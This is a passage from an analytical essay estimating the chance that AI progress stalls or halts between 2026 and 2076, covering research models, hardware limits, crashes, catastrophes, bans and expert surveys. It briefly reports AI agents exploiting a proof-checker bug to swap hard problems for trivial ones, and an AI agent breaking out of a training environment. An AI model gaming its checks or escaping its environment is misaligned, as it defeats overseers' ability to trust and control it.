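The later decades look much more like a stall. From 2066 to 2076, efficiency would rise by 24% at β = 1 and by 7% at β = 3.1. A coarse measure might miss a 7% gain over ten years, and someone using one could fairly call the result a lasting halt. Flat inputs could therefore lead to something close to that milder event.

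In this model, progress stalls for the whole period only if effort collapses quickly. With β and λ both equal to 1, efficiency would still rise about 2.6-fold before levelling off if effort halved every year. If effort fell at once to 1% of today's level and stayed there, efficiency would rise 55% by 2076. At 0.1%, it would rise about 5%, which is small enough to overlook. An investment crash that left a tenth of today's researchers at work would not come close to causing a stall.

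### Efficiency gains may need growing compute

The calculation assumes that researchers could continue to improve algorithms on a fixed stock of computers, which may be too optimistic. Epoch AI argues in its piece on lead times that developers with less computing run fewer or smaller experiments and so have a harder time finding better algorithms. This is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure the effect.

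*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group tested the main innovations on small models and, even after adding other improvements from the literature, could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers would have gained little from those innovations if computing power had not grown.

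A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, which is a reasonable guess at the pace of progress that doesn't depend on scale. If progress starts at that rate instead of tripling each year, fifty years of flat effort at β = 1 would make algorithms about 22 times more efficient. This makes the slowdown worse but doesn't change the conclusion about a stall.

Computing can also grow while spending stays flat, because chips get better. If chip research stopped growing too, then going by the Moore's law figures, chip density would improve about as much over the next fifty years as it would in 22 years at the historical pace, provided that physics allowed it. A developer with a fixed budget could still buy much more computing in 2076 than in 2026.

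### Fewer people

Research effort could shrink because there are fewer people to do it. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones showed that if birth rates stay below replacement in models like this one, the population slowly dwindles, the flow of new ideas shrinks with it, and living standards level off. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". In an ordinary growth model, which assumes a growing population, living standards rise without limit.

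The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. He expects innovation to nearly stop once the world economy shrinks along with its population. He thinks this will last until subcultures with high birth rates, such as the Amish, have grown large enough to reverse the decline, which could take a very long time.

Both arguments are about periods longer than fifty years. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the 2080s, after the period ends. Population is already falling in China, Japan and much of Europe, which supply many AI researchers, but this can reduce the number of researchers only slowly. If that number dropped by 1% a year from 2027, the total work done by 2076 would be about a fifth lower than if it stayed constant. At β = 1, efficiency would rise 44-fold instead of 56-fold. Countries could offset the decline by moving more of their people into research.

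The philosopher William MacAskill combined these worries about ideas and people in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%. Stagnation here means economic growth slows without a global catastrophe. He argued that research effort had grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth had stayed the same or fallen a little.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thought 35% was far too high and gave 5%. A group of five forecasters that included Lifland also arrived at 5%, with individual answers from 1% to 10%. Lifland accepted that research effort had risen about that much, but doubted that productivity statistics capture the value of software and the internet. Lifland added that a new approach makes new easy discoveries possible. For example, soon after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers found that models do better when prompted to reason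 in steps. In the model, a new approach raises θ, and a smooth curve fitted to the old approach does not capture that increase.

Most of their disagreement, though, was about AI. Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100, and MacAskill about 33%. If it doesn't, Lifland's figures imply a 25% chance of stagnation and MacAskill's imply 52%. Neither stagnation estimate is independent evidence on whether AI will stall, because each already includes a forecast of AI progress. But they show how much the forecast for the rest of the economy depends on whether AI can do research.

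### AI as a researcher

The analysis so far assumes that people do the research. Training a scientist takes decades, but a company can copy an AI that does research as quickly as it can start another program. Genewein and colleagues compare this speed with the 18-fold increase in researchers that Moore's law required over four decades. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many of these AIs at the same cost after about 15 months.

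In the same model, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. As algorithms get more efficient, the same chips run more AI researchers, so effort S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and growth accelerates until something else limits it. If λ is smaller, growth still slows, but less sharply than it would without automation. It follows the same path as before, with β − λ in place of β. For example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, fifty years on fixed chips would bring six years' worth of progress (the table's second row) instead of four.

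In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group members' models had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that date.

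The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team but no AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They drew on many sources of evidence, but the METR report, whose estimate is very uncertain, influenced them most.

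Naam (2026) had reached a much more sceptical conclusion in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that progress keeps needing exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace.

METR's estimate doesn't settle this. A 1.7-fold speed-up shows that AI is now a large part of the research effort, but Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time. No developer has tested whether the loop could keep going on a fixed stock of chips. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. If Naam's figure is right, flat inputs should slow AI progress, but there is no reason to expect a stall.

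Genewein and colleagues describe several things that could weaken the loop. Automated researchers still have to wait for experiments, and thinking faster does little to get a chip factory built sooner. They also need a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. In one case study, a group of AI agents was trying to prove hard mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the automated proof checker. The bug let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. A research programme with a similar fault could appear to make steady gains while its systems got no better. Such a failure might badly slow automated research, but human researchers could still continue at roughly their old pace.

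### Physical ceilings

The research model puts no upper limit on A, but real technologies have limits. The limit physicists understand best is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Practical chips will reach other limits well before that one. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. If efficiency rose 40% a year, chips would reach that level in about 16 years.

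Conventional chips will therefore probably reach their limit within the fifty years, perhaps around 2040. That would make a lasting halt more likely by removing one of the main sources of progress for the rest of the period, unless a different kind of hardware took over. It can't cause a stall across the whole fifty years, because reaching the limit would itself be a large advance. Algorithms could also keep improving on the final generation of chips.

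### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Some tasks have limits of their own. A weather forecast for a particular day next year can't be much more accurate than the seasonal average, because small errors in today's measurements grow too quickly. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner, however clever its designers are. Playing provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer.

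But limits like these are little help in predicting where AI will stop. Genewein and colleagues note that chess programs play extremely well without searching anything close to every possible line of play, and good approximations exist for many other hard problems. Often we can find out how good an approximation can get only by building and running it.

Intelligence has a theoretical upper bound under the Legg–Hutter score, which defines it as average performance across all tasks that a computer could pose, with more weight on simpler ones. A mathematical ideal called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely as they get more computing power. The simplest of these programs need resources that grow extremely fast, so the theory can't be used to predict the pace of progress, but nothing in it makes the human level a natural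 stopping point.

Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely for more practical reasons. Unlike people, computers can take in several books in seconds, and developers can give them more memory or speed up their processing. Developers can also copy a system with everything it has learned, and let thousands of copies share what each one finds out. Even if no single system became much more capable than a person, a developer could run millions of them and organise them like a company or a research field. Genewein and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how many kinds of problem such groups could solve better than their members.

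Genewein and colleagues' strongest counterexample is what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out. They think a model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI could level off once it has mastered what people already know, and further advances would require systems that form new concepts from raw observations and test them by experiment. Progress would then be limited to the pace of laboratory science, which is slow by the standards of 2026 but has rarely stalled for fifty years.

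## Events that could halt AI for decades

Limits on money, chips and researchers would slow AI gradually, but an event from outside the field could stop it suddenly. The main candidates are a collapse in investment, a global catastrophe and a deliberate ban. To cause a whole-period stall, one of these would have to happen before AI makes its first significant gain of 2027 and stop the work in every country until the end of 2076. A lasting halt would be much easier to cause, because it could begin decades later.

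### An investment crash

Technology companies are spending so much on AI that a crash would be very painful. They were on course to add $745 billion in 2026 alone (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*), and they have promised far more for later years. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, covering data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

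Companies are also borrowing more of the money they invest in AI. According to Carrier Management (2025), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, research director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), saw no "enormous links from the debt channel" in October 2025, and IMF data showed that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the dot-com boom of 1995 to 2000. A year later the IMF was more worried. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies with the biggest data centres now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024.

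The IMF examined 14 deals in which investors put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into financially weaker AI firms. In return, those firms promised $1.4 trillion in future purchases of chips and services. If AI disappoints, the investors lose their expected sales and the value of their stakes at once.

The Bank of England estimates that the largest data-centre companies have debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than that in market value, though prices partly rebounded.

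These warnings don't include probabilities. But US shares have lost about half their value three times since 1970, so a severe stock market crash in the next fifty years is close to certain. AI companies now owe so much that 2027 could easily be riskier than most years.

A financial crash would halt AI only if it also ended the research. *The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026), a forecast by a little-known newsletter writer, argues that investors can lose their money while AI keeps running. It projects about $3.8 trillion of capital spending from 2023 to 2030, most of it probably unprofitable, partly because of delays in getting power. A major US transmission line takes about ten years to build, far longer than a data centre, and in Hunchfox's model a project loses money if it waits more than three or four years for power. The owner may then have to sell at a loss, but the building still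 works, and the new owner can charge less for computing because it paid less for the building.

In most earlier investment busts, the technology kept spreading even as investors lost money. British railway shares lost well over half their value after the mania of the 1840s, yet the network nearly tripled in length between 1844 and 1850. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies used the cable, and the number of people online more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. The Nasdaq took fifteen years to regain its peak of March 2000, but the internet kept improving during that time.

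AI chips left over from a crash would stay useful for less time than rails or cables, because they wear out and newer chips soon make them uneconomic to run. The worst kind of crash would also come with evidence that the methods had reached their limits. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, notes that earlier AI winters usually followed both research that exposed a technique's limits and failures in practical use. But AI improved through both winters on a tiny fraction of today's budget, and in the standard research model a tenth of today's effort would still bring large gains over fifty years. Governments that see AI as a strategic technology could also pay for research when investors won't. So although a crash is the most likely of these events, it is probably the least likely to stop progress for decades.

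### War, pandemic and collapse

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast the risks of global catastrophes. They included experts on the risks and "superforecasters", who had good records on short-range questions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute compares the results with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, over about a hundred years. The experts' overall figures are in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

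If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years converts to a fifty-year probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(50/n). Ord's estimate covers 100 years, so n is 100. The tournament's estimate covers late 2022 to 2100, so n is 78.

| Event | Whose estimate | As published | Over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, any cause | Ord | 16.7% by 2120 | 8.7% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | Ord | 10% by 2120 | 5.1% |
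| Death of over 10% of humanity, any cause | Superforecasters | 9% by 2100 | 6% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, any cause | Experts | 20% by 2100 | 13% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% by 2100 | 2.6% |
| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | 1% by 2100 | 0.6% |
| Extinction, any cause | Experts | 6% by 2100 | 3.9% |

These figures are the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the fifty years, but a catastrophe could cause a stall lasting the whole period only if it happened at the very beginning. The superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, or about 0.1% a year. Even if one catastrophe in five stopped AI for fifty years, which seems high, catastrophes would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a whole-period stall.

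A disaster can kill many people without stopping technological progress. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population and sped up the development of computers. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people, well under 1% of the population, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the first year of the pandemic. A catastrophe that killed 10% would be far worse, but some countries with good laboratories might escape the worst of it.

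A large nuclear war is the clearest case of a disaster that might leave no country able to continue AI research. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that after a war between the United States and Russia, smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests and starve more than five billion people. With food that scarce, survivors would have little reason to work on AI.

Catastrophe forecasts also leave out smaller wars that could disrupt the supply of chips. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply while killing far fewer than 10% of humanity. New cutting-edge factories take years to build, so the shortage might last most of a decade. But researchers could still use the chips already installed and keep looking for better algorithms.

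### How long recovery takes

Almost all the evidence on recovery comes from places that could get help from an intact outside world. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that the typical Japanese city bombed in the Second World War regained its former relative size within about fifteen years. South Korea was poor and in ruins when the Korean War ended in 1953. Thirty years later, with help from foreign technology and customers, Samsung had developed a memory chip only a few years behind the best in the world.

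Recovery from a worldwide disaster could take longer than recovery from a regional one, because no undamaged country could sell replacement machines. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and England's population took roughly 250 years to recover. Technology recovered much sooner, since Gutenberg was printing books about a century after the plague arrived. Nobody knows which of these recoveries is the better guide to a modern collapse, which would also break supply chains far more complicated than any in medieval Europe.

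After a collapse, people would have to get AI back to its 2026 level before they could advance it further. Thousands of people have copies of open models, some of which would probably survive. Textbooks and papers would survive in many places, so engineers would know which methods work. Getting from the transistor to ChatGPT took 75 years, and a second attempt with instructions should be faster. Still, a collapse that destroyed the chip industry everywhere could plausibly keep AI below its 2026 level for fifty years. Among events not intended to stop AI, it is the most credible cause of a halt that long.

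### Disasters caused by AI

AI is the largest risk on Ord's list. The tournament's AI experts gave it a 12% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2.1%. But most of this risk has little effect on the probability of a stall lasting the whole period. If a disaster requires systems better than the best of December 2026, AI will have progressed before it happens. Progress might also continue afterward, because AI systems that had escaped human control could keep improving themselves or one another.

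Today's AI systems could cause a disaster that stops AI development, for example by helping someone release a dangerous virus. The virus could do lasting damage, but even if it didn't, governments might forbid further development.

### Bans that held and bans that failed

*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, argues that even a technology as valuable as AI could be stopped. It says that states and inventors have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, often ones that people at the time thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many need further study.

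Some of these cases are striking examples of restraint. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that nobody built. More than thirty states started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most of them gave up. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for around 250 years. The decline of electric cars looks less like restraint. They were popular in the United States around 1900, and buyers may have turned away from them partly because they thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. A list of technologies that people dropped will always include many that didn't work well enough.

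| Restraint | What held | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, convention of 1972 | Almost every state has formally renounced them | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for about twenty years |
| Human cloning, bans from the late 1990s | No confirmed birth of a cloned person | Animal cloning improved, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by 2018 |
| Nuclear tests, treaties of 1963 and 1996 | The United States stopped in 1992 and kept to that for over thirty years | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested after 1996 |
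| Poison gas shells, declaration of 1899 | Very little once a major war began | Armies used gas on a large scale from 1915 |
| Gene-edited babies, broad scientific consensus | Nearly all laboratories complied | He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 |

Most of the bans that lasted required only small sacrifices. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the army that uses them. Few people want to be cloned. The main nuclear powers had already run more than enough tests, and they could use computer simulations to maintain their weapons.

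These bans also forbade a particular use or product while the science behind it advanced. Biology, for example, has made enormous progress since 1972. To stall AI, a ban would have to forbid improvement itself, which has almost no modern precedent. Tokugawa Japan may come closest, but it could keep its restrictions only while it was isolated. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

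Technologies have been easier to restrain when they needed long development before earning any money, when one institution controlled them, or when the public found them repellent. AI earns money at every stage of development, and many companies in several countries develop it. It comes closest to meeting the third condition, since it is unpopular in many Western countries.

### Proposals and politics in late 2026

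The idea of limiting AI has moved from campaigners to AI companies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

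Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. According to The Rundown AI, an earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly gave no numerical trigger for a pause, no duration and no agreed enforcement.

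OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits that would loosen as safety methods improved. This is a plan for slower progress, and the document calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Still, a rule that made developers wait for adequate safeguards could cause long delays if the safeguards proved hard to build. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder.

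Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training environment in September. The pause applied only to OpenAI, which said it came at "a real competitive cost" and uses this as its main argument for rules that bind everyone.

Any worldwide ban would need the United States and China to take part. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation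 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

There is more cooperation on AI than most people expected a few years ago, but none of it would stop anyone from training a better model. Campaigners have proposed a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and forbids some research, while leaving existing systems in use. The treaty is meant to produce something close to a stall lasting the whole fifty years. To cause such a stall, it would have to be in force within months, and no government is negotiating it.

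### Whether a long ban could hold

Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI would know where to look, because the biggest training runs need vast amounts of power and specialised chips from a handful of factories. Biological weapons laboratories are harder to find because they can fit inside ordinary buildings. If the United States and China both wanted the ban, they could use the chip supply to put pressure on nearly everyone else.

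Temporary rules can also become permanent without anyone planning it. After setting up a new nuclear regulator in 1975, the United States went decades without both starting and finishing a new reactor. California made it very hard to build houses in many of its cities, even though houses are extremely valuable and no police state enforces the rules. Once a restriction exists, officials and voters get used to it, and some businesses come to depend on it. After an AI disaster that killed millions, politicians might find a ban hard to repeal even forty years later.

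A ban could become easier to evade as hardware improves. If computing per dollar kept improving about 1.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $300,000 after twenty years, and inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as giant data centres. At 1.2-fold a year, it would cost about $26 million after twenty years and $110,000 after fifty. Physical limits on conventional chips might slow these improvements. If they didn't, the ban would also have to cover ordinary chips, including those in phones and games consoles, and voters who supported a ban on superintelligence might not support that.

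Better algorithms would make a ban harder to enforce, because they can spread in a message. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier and become widely available. Researchers with an open model and a modest stock of chips could keep experimenting in secret. Governments would have the strongest motive to cheat, since each would fear that others already were. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention that banned such weapons.

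Even under a ban, one secret system clearly better than the best of 2026 would end a fifty-year stall, and so would a big fall in the cost of running the permitted systems. A ban would therefore have to stop engineers from making existing AI cheaper, which few of its supporters want. The argument for a durable ban supports a long slowdown or a lasting halt in public AI much better than it supports fifty years with no progress anywhere. A ban could perhaps hold for ten or twenty years after a frightening disaster, but enforcing it in every country and every secret laboratory for fifty years seems very hard.

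### Combining halts and recoveries

A simple model can combine these events. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate for a complete halt from any cause is 1%, meaning that in any year without a halt, there is a 1% chance that one begins. Suppose also that a halt has a 5% chance of ending each year, however long it has lasted, so that halts last twenty years on average. The superforecasters' rate for catastrophes was only about 0.1% a year, so most of the 1% would have to come from crashes, bans and smaller wars. That is a fairly pessimistic assumption, because those events rarely seem able to stop AI everywhere.

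The chance of at least one halt in fifty years is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 50) = 39%.

Many of these halts would end before 2076. The chance that AI is in a halt on the last day of the period would be about 16%. A halt counts as lasting only if it has gone on for at least ten years by then, and the chance that AI is in a lasting halt would be about 9%.

For a whole-period stall, a halt has to begin in the first year and then last fifty years:

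0.01 × e^(−50/20) = 0.01 × 0.082 = 0.08%.

If one halt in twenty never ends, because civilisation doesn't recover or a ban becomes permanent, the probability of a whole-period stall rises to 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.082), or about 0.13%. The probability of a lasting halt rises only to about 10%.

In the original version, at least one halt is almost 500 times as likely as a stall that lasts the whole period. Timing accounts for most of this gap, because a halt can begin in any of the fifty years but a whole-period stall must begin in the first. This lowers the probability about 39-fold. Only 8% of halts would last fifty years, which lowers it another twelvefold.

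The average length is the assumption that matters most, and the one with the least evidence behind it. With the hazard rate still at 1% and no permanent halts, the results are:

| Average length of a halt | Chance of a lasting halt | Chance of a whole-period stall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% | 0.007% |
| 20 years | 9% | 0.08% |
| 50 years | 19% | 0.4% |

Increasing the assumed length of a halt from ten years to fifty multiplies the chance of a lasting halt by about six and the chance of a whole-period stall by more than fifty. Doubling the rate at which halts begin only doubles the chance of a whole-period stall. To improve the estimate, forecasters should therefore spend more time on how halts end than on how often they begin.

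The model's timing rule is also loose, because it counts any halt that begins in 2027 as early enough for a whole-period stall. AI has been improving so quickly that a good measure of progress would probably show a gain within a few months. If the halt had to begin in the first three months, the chance of such a stall would fall from 0.08% to about 0.02%.

### Shared causes

One disaster can lead to another, but the model treats every halt as a single event with a single ending. A war could destroy chip factories, ruin the companies that depend on them and make governments determined to control dangerous technology. A crash could make a ban easier to pass, since fewer voters and investors would lose from it. AI progress could then resume only once every obstacle was gone.

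Suppose each halt has two causes that begin together and last twenty years each on average, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them outlasts fifty years is 16%, about twice the original 8%. If the second cause begins only when the first ends, as when a country rebuilds its factories and then bans their use for AI, the chance rises to 29%. With the hazard rate unchanged, the probability of a whole-period stall would then be about 0.3%.

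A cause shared by several of these events can also shorten a halt. Governments at war might pay for AI research that private investors had abandoned, and a country that feared its rivals might break a ban sooner.

The causes most likely to strike early are different from the ones most likely to last. A crash could begin in January 2027, but AI would probably keep improving through it. A worldwide ban could last much longer, but AI would keep improving while governments negotiated it. A large nuclear war could start immediately and halt AI for decades. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%, or about 0.06% a year, and not every such war would keep AI below its 2026 level for fifty years. If war is the main way a stall could begin early enough to last the whole period, 0.08% is probably too high an estimate for the chance of such a stall.

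## What forecasters have predicted and how well they have done

Surveys of AI experts usually ask when AI will reach some high level of ability, and rarely ask how likely it is to stop improving. The answers can still give an upper limit on the chance of a whole-period stall. AI that could do most human jobs would be well ahead of the best systems of December 2026, so anyone who gives it a 90% chance of existing by 2076 can give at most a 10% chance to a stall lasting until then. The limit is loose because that 10% must also cover slowdowns, lasting halts and steady progress that falls short of the target.

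### What the surveys imply

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. Asked when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", they gave median years of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

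The medians leave out people who ticked "never", as 28 of the 170 did for the 90% level. If everyone else named a year, about 71 people, or 42% rather than half, saw at least a 90% chance of such AI by 2075. They left at most a 10% chance for everything that could prevent it by then, including a stall.

Those 28 people may still have thought that such AI would probably arrive. Someone who was 85% sure of this, and never expected to be surer, would also have ticked "never" for 90%. Seven people ticked it for the 50% level and two, or 1.2%, for the 10% level. A blunter question drew much more pessimistic answers at a 2006 conference held fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop. Of 123 people who voted, 50 said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years, though even those answers aren't forecasts of a stall.

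AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading venues to take the 2023 survey, and 15% took part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation.

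| Survey | Respondents in the whole survey | Target | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows describe almost the same event, but their dates are 69 years apart. The occupations figure puts more than half of the probability after 2076, so it is too loose to be useful as an upper limit on the chance of a stall. It also makes the other dates harder to believe. The answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. The even-odds date for machines doing every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, but 34 years away when they asked for the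 chance by a given year. They averaged the two sets of answers because they didn't know which was more accurate.

Forecasts for late dates, which matter most here, also depend on how the analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three points, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which always climb to 100% in the end, so these curves can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every task.

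Asking about a stall directly might not help much. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Different ways of asking produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, and the low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events. People asked for the chance of a fifty-year stall as a percentage might well say 3%, but the same people might say one in 100,000 if they first saw the odds of being struck by lightning.

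The 2023 survey's most relevant question was how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of one input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed it the most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. So many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues wondered whether respondents had understood the question.

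*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports what a panel of experts predicted in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. The survey defines this as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier date, 2047.

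Multiplying 80% by 75% gives roughly a 60% chance by 2065, though a product of medians is only a rough guide. That leaves up to 40% for a stall lasting until 2065, and up to 20% for one lasting until 2100. The answers don't show how the experts would divide those figures among a stall, a slowdown, a war and a panel unable to agree on what had happened.

### The assumption that science continues

Several of these surveys asked people to ignore some of the main things that could stop AI. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts has used the same condition for its question about when machines could do every task, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) applies it to the estimates from both 2016 and 2022. A 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to assume that no global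 catastrophe would halt progress.

The condition is reasonable for a survey meant to learn what AI researchers know about AI, since they have no special knowledge of nuclear war. But it excludes wars, pandemics and the collapse of civilisation, which are among the few events that could halt AI quickly and for decades. It is unclear whether it also excludes a worldwide ban or a collapse in funding. Respondents might disagree, for example, about whether a ban is a major negative disruption to science or ordinary politics.

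To get an unconditional figure, a forecaster has to put the missing risks back. Suppose a person gives a 90% chance of the target by 2075 without a disruption and 40% with one, and thinks a major disruption has a 15% chance of happening. The overall chance is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 82.5%,

so the upper limit on a stall rises from 10% to 17.5%. The change can be much larger, in proportion, for a very unlikely event. If a person thinks there is a 0.01% chance of a whole-period stall from causes within AI and 0.05% from wars and bans, a survey with this condition would leave out five-sixths of the risk.

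AI Impacts did not attach the no-disruption condition to its question about every occupation. Expecting a major disruption probably explains only a small part of why the dates for every occupation are so much later than those for every task, though Grace and colleagues say it could conceivably explain the gap. The chance for every task passes 50% in 2047 and keeps rising, so disruption alone would have to be likely enough to keep the chance for every occupation below 50% for another 69 years. Their other suggestions seem more plausible. Respondents may have thought more about physical work when they read "occupations", or imagined employers adopting the machines when the question asked only whether the machines could exist. They had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and thinking through these examples may have made automating every occupation seem harder.

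The published wording of the Institute's 2100 question has no such condition, so the remaining 20% should include wars and bans. That 20% is therefore a better guide to the chance of a stall than the more famous figures.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has also considered a much nearer date. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it began in 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

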